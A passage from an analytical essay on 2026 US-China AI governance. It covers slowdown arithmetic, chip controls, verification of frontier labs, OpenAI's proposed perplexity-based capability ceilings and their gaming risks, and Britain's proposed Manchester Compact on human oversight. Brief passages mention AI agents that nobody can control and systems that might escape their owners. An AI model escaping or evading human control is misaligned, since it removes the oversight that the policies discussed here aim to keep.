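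Some arithmetic shows why he wants both. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, as MIRI's estimate implies, and both countries improve at the same speed. If the Americans slow to half speed, China catches up after 12 months. The Americans will have made six months' progress in that time, which gives them six extra months for safety research. If they slow to three-quarters speed, China takes 24 months to catch up, but they still gain only six. Whatever speed they choose, they cannot gain more time than their lead without falling behind.

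To gain Amodei's extra year or two without losing the lead, the United States therefore needs China to slow down as well. If export controls held China to three-quarters of its earlier speed, American companies could run at half speed for 24 months and gain a year, and an agreement could gain more. China might also slow down without either measure if it depends heavily on copying American advances, since there would be fewer to copy.

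This makes Amodei's combination of chip controls and diplomacy coherent from the American side. It looks much less attractive to China, which would have to accept verification while the United States kept restricting its access to chips. The United States could offer to relax those restrictions in return for verified limits, but Amodei's condition rules that out. Supporters of the controls can reply that no American government would agree to slow down without them.

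His first step also does not solve the verification problem in his third. An evaluator with an employee's access would see far more than the American inspectors at Votkinsk, who could not enter the Soviet missile factory. Anthropic can give METR that kind of access because both are American and METR lets the company redact its reports. Neither government is likely to give a rival's citizens the same access to its best laboratory, so the two governments would have to find evaluators they both trusted or rely on narrower checks.

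Anthropic has a commercial interest in much of this. Export controls, which it has lobbied for, hold back its Chinese competitors. In Senate testimony for the company in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has separately argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. It stopped serving Chinese-owned firms in September 2025, so it has few Chinese sales to lose.

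A general slowdown could also protect a leading company's position, although it would delay the better models that Anthropic hopes to sell. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). It therefore has reasons to appear both responsible and likely to keep growing. These interests do not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger, and METR's separate assessment supports his claim that progress has accelerated.

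### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits, closer to an arms control ceiling, on how far AI systems may exceed human ability. AI laboratories would agree on these limits and would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

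OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it gives the correct next words probabilities of one half, one quarter and one eighth, their geometric mean is one quarter, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower score means better prediction, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable in other ways.

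A limit on perplexity would have some advantages in a treaty. Perplexity is a single number, and developers already track similar numbers during training, so inspectors could in principle stop a run as it approached the limit. Unlike a limit on compute, it would also take account of better algorithms. If a company found a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the chips, inspectors could still judge how good the model was from its perplexity.

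Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

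Kaplan's last objection is serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out a long plan without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stop just short of the perplexity limit and keep improving its model by other means. It could also worsen its score by leaving material similar to the test out of the training data.

American and Chinese inspectors would also have to agree on a common method, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into pieces. They would need to keep the test text secret from developers and make sure the model they tested was the real one. The protected chips described in the section on verification might help with this, but would not show whether another model existed elsewhere.

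OpenAI also has an interest in its own proposal. A shared ceiling would let it spend less on racing and make it harder for competitors to overtake it, and it could keep selling its current products. Anthropic would benefit in much the same way, and each company would prefer a measure that restrains the other more. But both were willing to publish figures that would help a competitor judge their progress. This sets a modest precedent for disclosure, though both companies are under the same government.

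### Britain's Manchester Compact

On the day of OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

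The compact would, at least initially, be a set of principles and reporting rules, because none of those subjects is a limit on what anyone may build. That might make it easier to accept. It would also bring in countries outside the American–Chinese talks, as Yuyuan Tantian recommends.

The United States is the more obvious obstacle. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, supports dialogue but rejects "a globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Unless Washington changed its position, Burnham could probably get an American signature only on a text that required very little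 of American companies.

### Could the talks lead to a limit?

Sceptics can point out that since September the United States has tightened its chip controls and China has been working to make them irrelevant. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and American politics to strain the relationship. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says the two sides may start with something easier, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust.

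Optimists think AI safety could become one of the easier subjects. The Chinese government has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian found the people it interviewed more hopeful than they had been a few months earlier. One of them, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested his state could begin building trust while the federal government moved more slowly. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the two sides wanted a shared understanding of the main dangers, such as AI agents that nobody can control.

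The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would be a step toward this. Agreement on such requirements seems achievable, because each government could test its own companies' models without showing them to the other. But the requirements would not cover models that companies use only internally, perhaps to build more powerful ones, and these are the models that worry Amodei most.

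The optimists therefore have a good case for agreements on incidents and testing, which would require little of either side. They have much less evidence that both governments would prefer a verified limit on AI to continuing without one. Yuyuan Tantian wants clearer rules, but the Chinese government has not publicly offered to open its data centres. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and by November he had accepted only minimal, undefined ones.

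One difference from 1946 that favours an agreement is that both presidents now say humans must stay in control of AI, whereas Stalin and Truman each wanted the bomb for himself. If the two leaders believed that a more advanced system might escape its owner, they would have a reason to restrain themselves as well as each other. So far neither has given up anything valuable for that reason. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they will also have to address a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.
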